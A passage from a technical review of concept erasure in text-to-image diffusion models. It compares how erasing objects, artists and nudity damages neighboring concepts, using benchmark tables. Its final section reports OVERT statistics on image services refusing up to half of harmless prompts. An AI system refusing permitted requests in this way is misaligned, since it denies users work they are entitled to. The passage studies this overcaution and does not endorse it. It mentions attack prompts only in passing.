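The double-projection method of Zhang and colleagues does this in two steps. It first builds a replacement by projecting the target's vector onto the space spanned by a set of safe concepts, which keeps the part of the target that they share. In the main object tests they simplify this step to a single safe concept. The method then removes from the target's vector everything that lies in the span of the protected ones. Call the remainder $x$. The edit is

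$$\Delta=\frac{r\,x^\top}{|x|^2}$$

Protected vectors have no component along $x$, so their outputs don't change. The target's output changes by exactly $r$. For a short list, UCE's formula approaches this result as its penalty $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero.

In the earlier example, neighbor A would now stay still while the target moved the full distance. Neighbor B would move 0.19 and neighbor C 0.75, whereas both would move 0.60 without any protection. Protecting one neighbor exactly can therefore increase the damage to another that is not on the list.

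Zhang and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time and tested the other nine after each edit. The table gives the averages. "Target left" is the share of images in which the classifier still recognized the erased object, and "loss" is the fall in accuracy for the other nine, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Target left | Loss on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 |
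| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| FLUX, UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 |
| FLUX, double projections | 1.0% | 0.6 |

These are good results, but Zhang and colleagues say they designed the edit to leave the other objects' vectors unchanged. The test therefore measures how well protection works for concepts on the list. Most of the ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, also aren't close neighbors.

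#### Why protected concepts still change

Even listed concepts lost some accuracy, although in theory the edit is guaranteed not to change them. The guarantee covers only particular vectors, and a word's vector depends on its position in the prompt and the words around it. Protecting "church" on its own therefore doesn't fully protect "church" in "a stone church at dawn". Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to this effect. On FLUX, they edited the encoders' embedding layers, where position and context have not yet affected the vectors, and the loss was smaller.

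The list of protected phrases would soon run out of room if it included every possible phrase. A text vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so 768 independent protected vectors leave no direction in which to edit. Developers then have to relax the constraint. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the strongest directions in the list, which lets the listed concepts shift a little.

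Li and colleagues ran into this limit when they erased Van Gogh's style with a list of 1,734 artistic styles. With a plain null-space method, the average FID for four other painters was 50, worse than UCE's 44. To reduce the damage, they first calculated how far an unprotected edit would move each listed concept, much as in the worked example, and kept only those that would move more than average. This filter helped the most. They then added slight variations of the remaining concepts and protected two vectors that every image uses, the prompt's start marker and the empty prompt. The complete method, SPEED, lowered the average FID to 29.

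SPEED also worked much better with many targets. After it erased 100 celebrities, the detector still recognized the 100 protected ones in 86 percent of images, compared with 21 percent for UCE. Li and colleagues caution that a linear projection may not capture how concepts interact in the rest of the network, especially when the concepts are closely entangled.

Protection also becomes harder as a protected concept gets closer to the target, because less of the target's vector remains to edit. With one protected neighbor, the size of the edit is

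$$\lVert\Delta\rVert=\frac{|r|}{\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the neighbor and the target. At a cosine of 0.6 the edit is 1.25 times as large as $r$, and at 0.95 it is 3.2 times as large. The larger edit can move unlisted concepts further. If the target lies entirely within the span of the protected concepts, $x$ is zero and the method can't erase it at all.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) uses a softer rule, steering the value vectors during generation without changing the weights. It calculates which components the target shares with a small bank of concepts to keep, then scales those components down instead of removing them completely. A developer can protect a very close neighbor this way and still erase part of what it shares with the target, but the neighbor will then move too.

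## What erasing an object does to similar objects

Erasing "cup" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also makes the model about half as likely to draw a recognizable wine glass. Saha and colleagues report this result for four erasure methods. Losses on other benchmarks are smaller, usually no more than a quarter for similar objects and very small for unrelated ones. Erasing a harmful concept can cause much larger losses.

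Harmless objects suit these tests because a classifier can count the target and its neighbor separately, and people would rarely dispute the count. Harm categories overlap. If a model trained against violence stops producing a picture that is both violent and shocking, it isn't clear whether the training suppressed the target or a neighbor. Saha and colleagues limited their tests to objects and simple properties (size, color and material) so that recognition programs could check the results.

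With objects, researchers can also define in advance what a perfect edit would do. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) recommends testing concepts at the same level of detail, none of which contains another, so that a perfect edit to one would leave all the others unchanged. "Vehicle" and "car" would break this rule because a car is a vehicle. The researchers separately erased 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes with each of three methods, producing 900 edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one example, erasing George W. Bush damaged the model's picture of Tony Blair but not its picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger.

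### Cups and wine glasses

The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognized each object after Saha and colleagues erased "cup". It includes two methods not yet described. MACE combines a formula-based edit like UCE's with a separate LoRA for each erased concept, and SPM adds a small adapter to the model.

| Model | Cup | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 91 |
| UCE | 10 | 47 |
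| RECE | 8 | 45 |
| MACE | 10 | 43 |
| SPM | 10 | 41 |

Three question-answering models gave nearly the same rates. If we treat the wine glass as an untrained category, the transfer ratio is between 0.54 and 0.61.

Across the whole benchmark, six methods reduced recognition of everything outside the erased concept from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent. Recognition fell more for concepts closer to the target, as expected if similar text vectors move together.

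These averages are much worse than those in a benchmark by Wei and colleagues. Both teams erased the same 79 everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Wei's team found that models edited with UCE still drew randomly chosen objects 93 percent of the time. The prompts may explain part of the gap. Most of the prompts used by Saha and colleagues add properties to the object, and the team also erased combinations such as "blue couch". In their sample images, no edited model drew a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased. The shared color word could have caused this damage, or the resemblance between a couch and a chair, or both.

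### Properties that move to another object

An edited model may also draw the neighbor but give it a property that belonged to the erased object. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage. To measure it, they wrote prompts that named two objects and attached a property only to the erased one. After they erased "bench", for example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced wooden birds.

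The original model already put the property on the wrong object in 35 percent of images. After erasure, the rate rose to between 52 percent (UCE) and 61 percent (SPM), so only the increase of 17 to 26 percentage points is a side effect of the edits. Size was the property most often put on the wrong object.

The models' attention maps suggest how this happens. Before the edit, the word "wooden" mainly affected the part of the image where the bench was forming. The edit removed the bench but not the influence of "wooden", which shifted to the bird.

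Leakage occurs only when a prompt names the erased object, so someone who asks only for a bird wouldn't encounter it. But if a developer erased "knife" to prevent violent images, a prompt for a bloody knife beside a teddy bear might produce a bloody teddy bear. Saha and colleagues did not test such cases.

### Different kinds of neighbor

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, present EraseBench, a benchmark that groups neighbors by their relation to the target:

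- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Monet and Pissarro
- members of the same class, such as a goldfish and a guppy (the benchmark calls this group "subset-superset")
- concepts that form a pair, such as a lock and a key

They erased each target from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods and generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognized the requested concept. The "target" column covers the erased objects in the look-alike group.

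| Method | Target | Look-alike objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87 | 85 | 69 | 89 |
| UCE | 42 | 83 | 61 | 86 |
| ESD | 25 | 66 | 40 | 71 |
| MACE | 16 | 66 | 49 | 71 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9 | 64 | 27 | 65 |
| Receler | 8 | 65 | 23 | 58 |

For members of the same class, recognition fell from 92 percent to 67 with MACE, 60 with AdvUnlearn and 37 with Receler.

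Visual resemblance can't explain all of this damage. A key looks nothing like a lock, yet erasing "lock" cut recognition of keys from 98 percent to 50 percent with MACE and 30 percent with Receler. The two words often occur together, which may have brought their text vectors closer.

The damage also varies between neighbors of the same target. After MACE erased "goldfish", recognition of clownfish fell only from 100 to 96 percent, but recognition of guppies fell from 65 to 24 percent. The original model already had trouble with guppies, so the larger drop could reflect the same fragility that Bui and colleagues found in "oboe" and "bell cote". Erasing "cup" with MACE lowered recognition of saucers from 87 to 74 percent, a much smaller loss than Saha and colleagues found for wine glasses.

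The models could still generate unrelated objects. After any of the five methods erased "cat", "goat" or "seal", CLIP still recognized every generated hot air balloon and house.

#### Recognizable but distorted

A classifier may recognize a tiger even if its legs are in the wrong place, so Amara and colleagues also used a model trained on human feedback to score how free the images were of visible flaws. For neighbors of "cat", the score fell from 88 to 72 with UCE, 74 with MACE and 75 with AdvUnlearn. By this measure, UCE did as much damage as the other two, although it had looked almost harmless in the recognition averages. The results for neighbors of "goldfish" were similar.

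Eleven participants also compared pictures from the original and edited models, all of concepts that UCE had not erased. They preferred the original model's pictures for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them. Their answers were closer to neutral on which picture matched its label better.

Amara and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by adding neighbors such as "tiger" and "panther" to the list of concepts to keep. In their sample images, the neighbors improved but remained distorted, and cats, the erased concept, gradually reappeared as the list grew. One would expect this tradeoff when the protected concepts share much of the target's text vector.

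Erasing a concept together with its synonyms preserved neighbors better than erasing the concept alone. The average score for neighbors was 78 with synonyms and 72 without them. When the researchers added unrelated targets instead, the score was 71. The gain from synonyms is surprising, because one might expect a broader edit to do more damage.

### Similar objects compared with random ones

General damage to a model should affect similar and unrelated objects alike. To check for this, Wei and colleagues tested each edited model on 15 random objects and on the five objects ChatGPT listed as most similar to the target. The table shows how often a classifier found the requested object, in percent.

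| Method | Target | Random objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Ablating Concepts | 83.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

With MACE, random objects lost about 3 percentage points and similar objects lost 15, so general damage accounts for only a small part of the loss for similar objects. With ESD, random objects lost almost 7 points and similar objects lost 20, so general damage could account for about a third.

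The effects on similar and random artistic styles differed less. UCE lowered the rate for similar styles from 69 to 30 percent, but it also lowered the rate for random styles from 68 to 40 percent. Editing one style can evidently disturb styles that aren't among its closest neighbors.

#### Why the harm results need a different comparison

Wei and colleagues also erased the seven I2P harm categories. To avoid generating other harmful images, they used ordinary objects as the random concepts and safe concepts that look like the harm as the similar ones. The original model drew the objects 95 percent of the time and the safe look-alikes only 63 percent of the time. After erasure with MACE, the scores were 95 percent for the objects and 57 percent for the look-alikes, so most of the gap existed before the edit.

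Each score should be compared with the original model's score for the same kind of concept. By that measure, MACE did not change the score for random objects and lowered the score for look-alikes by 6 points. ESD lowered the score for random objects by 3 points and the score for look-alikes by 15, from 63 to 48 percent. This 24 percent relative loss for look-alikes is close to the 21 percent loss ESD caused among similar everyday objects.

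The test can't show whether erasing one harm suppresses another, because it includes no harmful neighbors.

### Neighbors of nudity, violence and disturbing content

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the removal of 33 targets from Stable Diffusion 1.5: celebrities, artists, fictional characters and three kinds of harm (nudity, violent content and disturbing content). They didn't use everyday objects as targets because few developers would want to remove something as general as a car. For the harms, they trained each method against all three at once.

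A measure called "pinpoint-ness" tracks how much erasing a target damages its neighbors. It uses the 100 words from WordNet, a database of English words, that have the highest CLIP similarity to the target. The edited model makes ten images of each word, and the score is the share of images that show the requested thing.

For the three harms, the original model scored 61 percent, UCE 57, Receler 33, MACE 13 and ESD 12. With ESD, none of the ten pictures for "baby" showed a baby, compared with all ten from the original model. None of the pictures for "machine" showed a machine, compared with eight from the original model.

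A concept can be close to the target by this measure without being close in meaning. When Moon and colleagues erased the cartoon character Pikachu, bananas appeared in two of ten pictures with ESD and one of ten with Receler, compared with eight of ten for the original model. With MACE, some bananas were the wrong color. Pikachu is yellow, so the edits probably suppressed the color along with the character.

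General damage to the model could plausibly explain the harm results. The original model scored 0.17 on ImageReward, which measures how well pictures satisfy everyday captions. It scored −0.01 on average after MACE erased a character and −1.40 after MACE erased the harms. A model that follows ordinary captions this badly would also fail on many words unrelated to the target. The benchmark has no random words for comparison, so it can't separate general damage from spillover to similar concepts. Wei and colleagues found that ESD and MACE left random objects nearly intact after erasing a single harm category. The greater damage in the benchmark may come from erasing three harms together or from the training settings.

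### Thorough erasure and spared neighbors

A low level of damage means little unless the method also removes the target. Benitez Pereira and colleagues recommend "equalization", which means adjusting the methods until they erase about equally well before comparing their side effects.

In the other benchmarks, the methods removed very different amounts of the target. Each cell in the table therefore shows the relative drop for the target, then for its neighbors, both in percent.

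| Method | Look-alike objects (Amara and colleagues) | Similar objects (Wei and colleagues) | Characters (Moon and colleagues) | Harms (Moon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | – | 11 / 0 | 52 / 4 | 32 / 26 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | – | – | 49 / 9 | 48 / 11 |
| UCE | 52 / 3 | 82 / 9 | 95 / 13 | 7 / 6 |
| Receler | 91 / 23 | – | 96 / 36 | 58 / 46 |
| MACE | 82 / 22 | 99 / 16 | 93 / 34 | 47 / 78 |
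| ESD | 72 / 22 | 89 / 21 | 93 / 43 | 47 / 80 |

Some methods spare neighboring concepts by erasing less. In Wei and colleagues' test, Ablating Concepts left similar objects intact but hardly removed the target. The same is true of UCE when it is applied to harm categories.

A test that uses only the target's name can also miss weak erasure. In Amara and colleagues' results for "cat", AdvUnlearn reduced cats to 19 percent but left kittens at 87 percent. Without the kitten result, the edit would look precise, because tigers remained at 99 percent. Receler reduced kittens to 2 percent, but tigers also fell to 27 percent.

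However, methods that erase a target equally well can damage neighboring concepts by very different amounts. On fictional characters, UCE, MACE and ESD all reduced the target by 93 to 95 percent, but neighbors lost 13 percent with UCE, 34 percent with MACE and 43 percent with ESD. UCE's edits also worked without the object's name. When Wei and colleagues used long descriptions that left it out, the erased object was absent from 74 percent of UCE's images, 71 percent of MACE's and 62 percent of ESD's.

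The difference is even larger for harms. Safe Latent Diffusion, MACE and ESD each reduced harmful images by 47 or 48 percent, but neighbors lost 11 percent with Safe Latent Diffusion, 78 percent with MACE and 80 percent with ESD. Damage to neighbors can therefore depend more on the method than on how much of the target it removes. Safe Latent Diffusion probably did less damage because its threshold spares harmless parts of the picture.

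### From cups to harms

The object tests show that erasing a concept can damage a neighboring one without damaging the whole model. The edits work the same way whether or not the neighbor is harmless, so erasure could plausibly damage a harmful neighbor too. A developer would welcome that damage if, for example, erasing "stabbing" made the model worse at generating "beheading", as erasing "cup" did for "wine glass".

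The size of the effect doesn't carry over to harms, though. In Moon and colleagues' tests, ESD removed half as much of the target for harms as for characters, but caused nearly twice the loss among neighbors. They also used different versions of ESD, ESD-x for characters and ESD-u for harms, and ESD-u is harder to confine to particular prompts. A cup is also a much narrower target than violence, so erasing it may require a smaller change to the model.

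EraseBench includes some sensitive targets with closely matched neighbors, such as "fight" and "boxing" or "blood" and "veins". For these, Amara and colleagues report only a combined score, the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the target is gone, how often its paraphrases are gone, and how often its neighbors survive. In the group that contains "fight", UCE scored 63, AdvUnlearn 58 and Receler 56. These scores can't show how much the neighbors suffered. A method that removed half of the target and half of its paraphrases but kept every neighbor would score

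$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{100}}=60$$

A method that removed the target and its paraphrases completely but kept only a third of the neighbors would also score 60.

These benchmarks test only methods that erase a named concept or steer away from it. They omit preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which produced the strongest spillover between harm categories. Those methods may also push pictures toward a generally pleasant style, so they could damage a different set of neighboring concepts. A test could apply AlignGuard's training to pairs of pictures with and without a cup, then count wine glasses, saucers and unrelated objects in the model's output.

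## What suppressing nudity does to harmless images

Suppressing nudity can make a model worse at drawing clothed people. In one of the most direct tests, researchers removed only the nudity from prompts, changing "a naked man" to "a man". After suppression, the score for how well the images matched these harmless prompts fell by 2 to 93 percent, depending on the method. Few studies test swimwear, medical images or classical art, and several studies treat painted or sculpted nudes as images the model should not produce.

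### Erasing "nudity" and erasing "garbage truck"

Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*. They erased "nudity" from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and "garbage truck" from another. For each other concept they tested, they generated 200 images before and after the edit and measured how far the CLIP score fell.

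Erasing "nudity" did the most damage to "naked", "men", "women" and "person", and hardly affected "garbage truck" or "bamboo". Erasing "garbage truck" damaged "boat", "car" and "bus" but left "women" and "naked" almost unchanged. In both cases the damage fell mainly on related concepts, but for nudity those include people, the most common subject in pictures.

Earlier methods tried to limit such damage by protecting a neutral phrase, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. The model's output for these phrases changed little in this experiment, so protecting them does little to preserve "person". When Bui and colleagues protected "person" itself while erasing "nudity", the model retained the other concepts much better.

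Their method, adversarial preservation, finds the concept to protect automatically. At each training step, it searches the vocabulary for the concept $a$ that the edit is currently disturbing most, then trains the model to keep it:

$$\min_{\theta'}\max_a\Bigl[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_\theta(n)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(a)-\epsilon_\theta(a)\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the erased concept and $n$ is a neutral phrase that replaces it. AGE, which came from many of the same researchers about three months later, searches for the replacement as well.

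On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 16.7 percent of the original model's images, 5.3 percent of ESD's and 3.6 percent of those made with adversarial preservation. Adversarial preservation also had a better FID than ESD on everyday captions, at 15.5 compared with 17.1. AGE later improved on both results. Pham and colleagues report that training on more varied contexts helps adversarial preservation keep other concepts intact.

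### Taking only the nudity out of the prompt

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 versions of nudity suppression on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The study measured suppression on 200 I2P prompts that always produced nudity in the original model. ChatGPT then rewrote each prompt without the nudity, and a question-answering model scored how well the new images fit the new prompts.

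They also used T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that checks whether a model draws objects in the right colors, shapes, textures, numbers and positions. The table shows the results for 11 of the 17 versions. The two middle columns give the percentage change from the original model's score.

| Method | Nudity prompts suppressed | Rewritten prompts | Composition | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | – | – | 17.9 |
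| UCE | 93.5% | −2 | +1 | 18.2 |
| Adversarial preservation | 93.0% | −3 | −7 | 17.5 |
| Receler | 95.0% | −4 | −7 | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −9 | −11 | 18.0 |
| ResAlign, utility version | 100% | −11 | −3 | 18.5 |
| RECE | 97.5% | −12 | −5 | 17.8 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −15 | 0 | 18.3 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −37 | −17 | 18.8 |
| ResAlign, safety version | 100% | −41 | −6 | 18.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −65 | −37 | 18.5 |
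| EraseDiff | 100% | −93 | −84 | 73.1 |

ACE is a good example of damage limited to concepts close to nudity. Its composition score did not change, but its score on the rewritten prompts fell by 15 percent. The safety version of ResAlign shows the same pattern more strongly. In 14 of the 17 versions, the score on the rewritten prompts fell more than the general composition score. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but the result is consistent with the damage to "men" and "women" in the 2024 experiment. With AdvUnlearn and EraseDiff, much of the loss is general damage, because their composition scores collapsed too.

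Adversarial preservation and ESD suppressed nudity on the same share of prompts, so they are easy to compare. Adversarial preservation lost 3 percent on the rewritten prompts and ESD lost 9 percent, so protecting the most disturbed concepts seems to help. But UCE did slightly better than either without searching for those concepts.

The exact ranking depends on the prompts and the score. Komaei Koma and colleagues also used CLIP to test neutral prompts from another collection, Six-CD. MACE lost only 8 percent and ESD 10 percent, but AdvUnlearn still did badly, losing 23 percent. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) also tests prompts that replace "a nude person" with "a person", and reports that the effect on a model's general usefulness varies by method.

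#### Edits that depend on the prompt

Most of these edits stay active for every prompt, including prompts for clothed people. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network to generate a LoRA correction from each prompt's text vector. The correction suppresses forbidden concepts but should be close to zero for unrelated ones, so the model handles those almost as it did before.

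This should protect a picture of a dog or a teapot. It may do less for a picture of a swimmer, because Wójcik and colleagues want the correction to extend to related concepts that the training didn't include. A prompt about a woman on a beach could be close enough to nudity to trigger it.

### Counting, colors and positions

Models trained to avoid nudity can also fail on prompts with no people in them. Komaei Koma and colleagues show examples for the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog" in which such models left out an object or gave it the wrong color. Models trained with the erasure method AdvUnlearn often ignored the first object in a prompt. Those trained with SalUn, another erasure method, tended to produce the same brick walls whatever the prompt.

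The losses varied by skill. ESD lowered the score for matching colors to objects by 27 percent, for placing objects correctly by 26 percent, and for numbers of objects by 10 percent, but it raised the score for shapes by 9 percent. The original model was already poor at placing objects, so a small absolute change in that score is a large percentage change.

In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, ACE suppressed nudity on 99.5 percent of the prompts with no average loss in composition, and the utility version of ResAlign suppressed it on all of them with a loss of 3 percent. These results fit only loosely with the consistent trade-off the researchers describe between erasing nudity and preserving composition.

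#### Three sets of GenEval results

GenEval is a smaller benchmark of the same kind. It has 553 prompts, such as requests for two objects or a certain number of one object, and automatically checks whether each picture complies. Three teams ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after suppressing nudity. Komaei Koma and colleagues averaged the scores from five tasks, Yousaf and colleagues from four, and Kumar and colleagues from all six. Their scores for the original model therefore differ (46, 61 and 42 percent), and only the relative changes are comparable. The table gives these changes in percent.

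| Method | Five tasks | Four tasks | Six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | +2 | – | – |
| UCE | −4 | – | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | – | −4 | +1 |
| RECE | – | −8 | −9 |
| AdvUnlearn | −10 | −11 | – |
| ESD | −11 | – | – |
| MACE | −16 | −41 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, nudity prompts only | – | – | +5 |

The teams agree closely on RECE and AdvUnlearn but not on MACE, perhaps because they used different versions of the edited model.

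Reinforcement learning with SafeDiffusion-R1's steering reward on nudity prompts alone raised the GenEval score from 42.1 to 44.1 percent, while RECE lowered it to 38.4 percent. The 2-point gain could be largely chance on a benchmark of this size, but there is no sign of damage. The main model reached 47.8 percent, which is less surprising because its harmless training prompts were similar to GenEval's.

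A poorly chosen reward can still ruin the model. Kumar and colleagues report a GenEval score of only 10.8 percent for one variant with a more varied set of safety phrases. Even the main model got worse on everyday captions, where its FID rose from 37 to 52, although its CLIP score hardly changed. They attribute the increase in FID to training on generated images, which makes the results look less like the test photographs. The increase would also fit a general shift toward a certain style of picture.

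### Why the usual scores miss the damage

In the test with rewritten prompts, AdvUnlearn's score fell by 65 percent, while its FID rose only from 17.9 to 18.5. FID measures pictures only as a group, and a CLIP score reduces the match between a picture and its prompt to one number. Yousaf and colleagues show cases where an edited model missed a bird's yellow beak or drew the wrong number of vases, yet the wrong picture got the higher CLIP score.

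TIFA measures the damage by breaking each prompt down into questions. For a prompt about two red vases, the questions might be whether there are vases, how many there are and what color they are. A vision-language model answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions.

The table compares the three scores for nudity suppression on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column is the share of prompts that still produced nudity, averaged across four sets of attack prompts and the sexual prompts in I2P.

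| Method | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | Nudity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| RECE | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| STEREO | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 2.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 59.8% |
| MACE | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 7.4% |

DES has a better FID score than the original model and the best of all the methods, but it scores below RECE and Safe Latent Diffusion on TIFA. Those two stay closest to the original, but they also leave the most nudity, so they are not better safeguards. AdvUnlearn ranks third by FID and second to last by TIFA.

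The CLIP score is more reliable than Yousaf and colleagues suggest. It ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. But it makes the losses look small. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score fell by 10 percent, while its TIFA score fell by 17 percent. CLIP also doesn't show which subjects are most affected. DES lost 13 points on questions about food, but its CLIP score was about the same for food as for other subjects.

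#### Text vectors that move too close together

Food has no obvious connection with nudity. Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder, which DES and AdvUnlearn retrain. If $z_i$ is the vector for prompt $i$ and $\bar z$ is the average over $B$ harmless prompts, the spread of the vectors is

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

DES reduced the spread to 80 percent of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to about 72 percent. With the vectors closer together, the image generator has less information to distinguish one prompt from another. The retraining also changed which prompts were nearest neighbors. Under DES, food prompts lost the most spread and were among those whose neighbors changed most.

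A training experiment supports this explanation. When Yousaf and colleagues added a penalty to DES for any loss of spread, the TIFA score rose from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding a second penalty, which preserves the similarities between neighboring prompts, raised the score to 75.4, almost as high as the original model's. With both penalties, the model produced nudity for only 1.2 percent of prompts.

The second penalty had to account for nudity because even harmless prompts can point partly in the direction of "nudity". A model that keeps all its original similarities may therefore still be able to generate the unwanted content. In a smaller test, 14 percent of Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded with a plain version of the penalty. With a version that shifts the vectors toward "nudity" before comparing them, 3 percent succeeded, and the CLIP score was almost the same.

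Preference tuning also reduces accuracy somewhat. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AlignGuard lowered the TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9, and the score on questions about activities fell by more than 5 points. The model was trained against all seven harm categories, so the loss can't be attributed to suppressing nudity alone.

### Swimwear, statues and medical scenes

None of these benchmarks measures how well a model still draws a swimmer, a surgical diagram or a Greek statue. Researchers disagree about which of these pictures are harmless, which is one obstacle to measuring this.

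*SACE* (2026) tests erasure with a prompt for a Renaissance-style oil painting of a reclining nude. *CGCE* (2025) does the same with a historical painting of the philosopher Diogenes, who has thrown away his clothes, and a scene of someone preparing a medicinal bath for a sick partner. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), an automated judge marks a picture of a nude white statue as a violation of its nudity policy. The developer of a children's app might want all of these pictures removed, but an art teacher would consider their removal damage, and the tests would still record it as a success.

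Swimwear has a similar problem. The four-label test by Kil and colleagues classes it as partly violating, and many studies count every body part that NudeNet detects. Kumar and colleagues report that 342 of the original model's 646 detections on I2P were feet, bellies or armpits. A method can therefore improve its total by covering parts of the body that ordinary beach photographs show. With AdvUnlearn, detected bellies fell from 171 to zero. The I2P prompts didn't ask for beach photographs, so this doesn't prove that the model can no longer draw one, but keeping that ability wouldn't improve its score.

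Adversarial preservation does worse on a total that includes feet than its effect on nudity would suggest. Bui and colleagues found that it removed more of the sensitive body parts than ESD and UCE did but left more feet visible. They think the feet remain because the method often protects concepts such as "person", whose text vector is closer to "feet" than to "female breast".

Other checks don't measure the effect on harmless images close to nudity. Moon and colleagues test whether an edited model still draws everything else in a prompt that names the target, but they leave out nudity and the other harms because these tend to affect the whole prompt. As recently as October 2026, *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* checked for side effects of nudity suppression with 1,000 general harmless prompts. A better test would use matched prompts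 for swimmers, breastfeeding, skin examinations and classical sculpture, and have people who work with such pictures judge whether the results are usable. Without such a test, the harm to medical and art users is plausible but unmeasured.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

More evidence is available on complete image services, which often refuse harmless requests. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but are not, in nine categories. They tested five systems on 200 prompts per category, or 100 for the web version of DALL-E 3. These are the percentages of prompts that the systems refused.

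| System | Sexual content | Violence | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68 | 33 | 29 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62 | 87 | 36 |
| DALL-E 3, web | 37 | 34 | 52 |
| DALL-E 3, API | 34 | 15 | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The systems that blocked more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The refusal rates overstate how often an ordinary user would be refused, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. Newer systems may behave differently.

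These refusals come largely from filters on the prompt or the finished image, not from spillover in training, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out models with erased concepts. They also excluded prompts for visual look-alikes, such as red paint that resembles blood, because people use such prompts to get around safeguards. A look-alike test for edited models would need those prompts.

Users can see when a model refuses a prompt, but an edited model may return a picture with a missing object or an added coat and no explanation. Rewording a refused prompt helps only partly. When a language model rewrote the harmless prompts in the sexual-content category, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 68 to 51 percent, but only 66 percent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.
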